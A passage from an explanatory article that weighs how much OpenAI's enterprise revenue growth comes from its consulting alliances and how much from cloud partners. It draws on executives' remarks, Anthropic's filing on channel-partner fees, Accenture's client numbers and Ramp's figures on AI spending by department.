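OpenAI's executives have not credited the consultancies with any particular revenue. In the April note, Dresser did not link the business share of revenue to the four firms. In November, Friar attributed the growth in business revenue to coding and cybersecurity products and the arrival of OpenAI's "dots" agents in companies. Small and medium-sized companies seldom hire McKinsey or BCG, but she said OpenAI's business with them had grown faster than in the previous six quarters, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

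The partners Friar did discuss were cloud companies. She said Anthropic's success had shown her how powerful it was to sell through other companies' clouds, which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had largely prevented. She expected such sales to become an important source of growth in 2027. OpenAI's agreement with Amazon, signed in the same week as the alliances, may therefore matter more to its revenue than the alliances do.

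Anthropic's filing supports her view of the cloud providers. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales, about $2.2 billion, through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. It paid them about $351 million for those sales.

The filing is less clear about consultancies. It attributes most of the rise in Anthropic's sales and marketing costs in the first half of 2026 to "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners", according to *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026). A "channel partner" can be a cloud company, a reseller or a consulting firm. At the 2025 rate of 16 cents per dollar of sales, $2.7 billion would correspond to about $17 billion of sales through partners, more than Anthropic's entire revenue of $16.3 billion for the half-year. Either the cloud companies took a larger cut than before or other partners received part of the money.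 Consultancies could have received some of it, but the initial fund for Anthropic's whole consulting network was only $100 million.

The consulting firms probably supplied only a small part of the growth in OpenAI's business revenue, judging roughly from Accenture's results. About 400 clients began advanced AI work with Accenture in its last financial year. If all of them used OpenAI and together accounted for a tenth of the $2.5 billion increase in OpenAI's quarterly business revenue, each would have had to raise its spending by about $625,000 in one quarter, or $2.5 million a year. A large bank could do that, but a client with a small first project could not, and many of the 400 must have chosen other suppliers. The other three firms may also have added customers.

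Ramp's new figures on spending by department are the best sign of the kind of change the alliances were meant to produce. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks they may be using models for customer service chatbots, the kind of work OpenAI released Presence for. But the figures cover every supplier and do not show who installed the systems. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the classified spending, and they can usually adopt a coding agent without a consultant.

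OpenAI could settle much of this question by publishing the revenue from customers that its consulting partners introduced or served, though that figure could overstate or understate the partners' influence. If Accenture helps a bank that had already decided to buy Frontier, OpenAI might record the contract as a partner sale. If McKinsey persuades a company's board to use OpenAI's models and the company later buys them through Amazon, OpenAI might not count the sale as a partner's.
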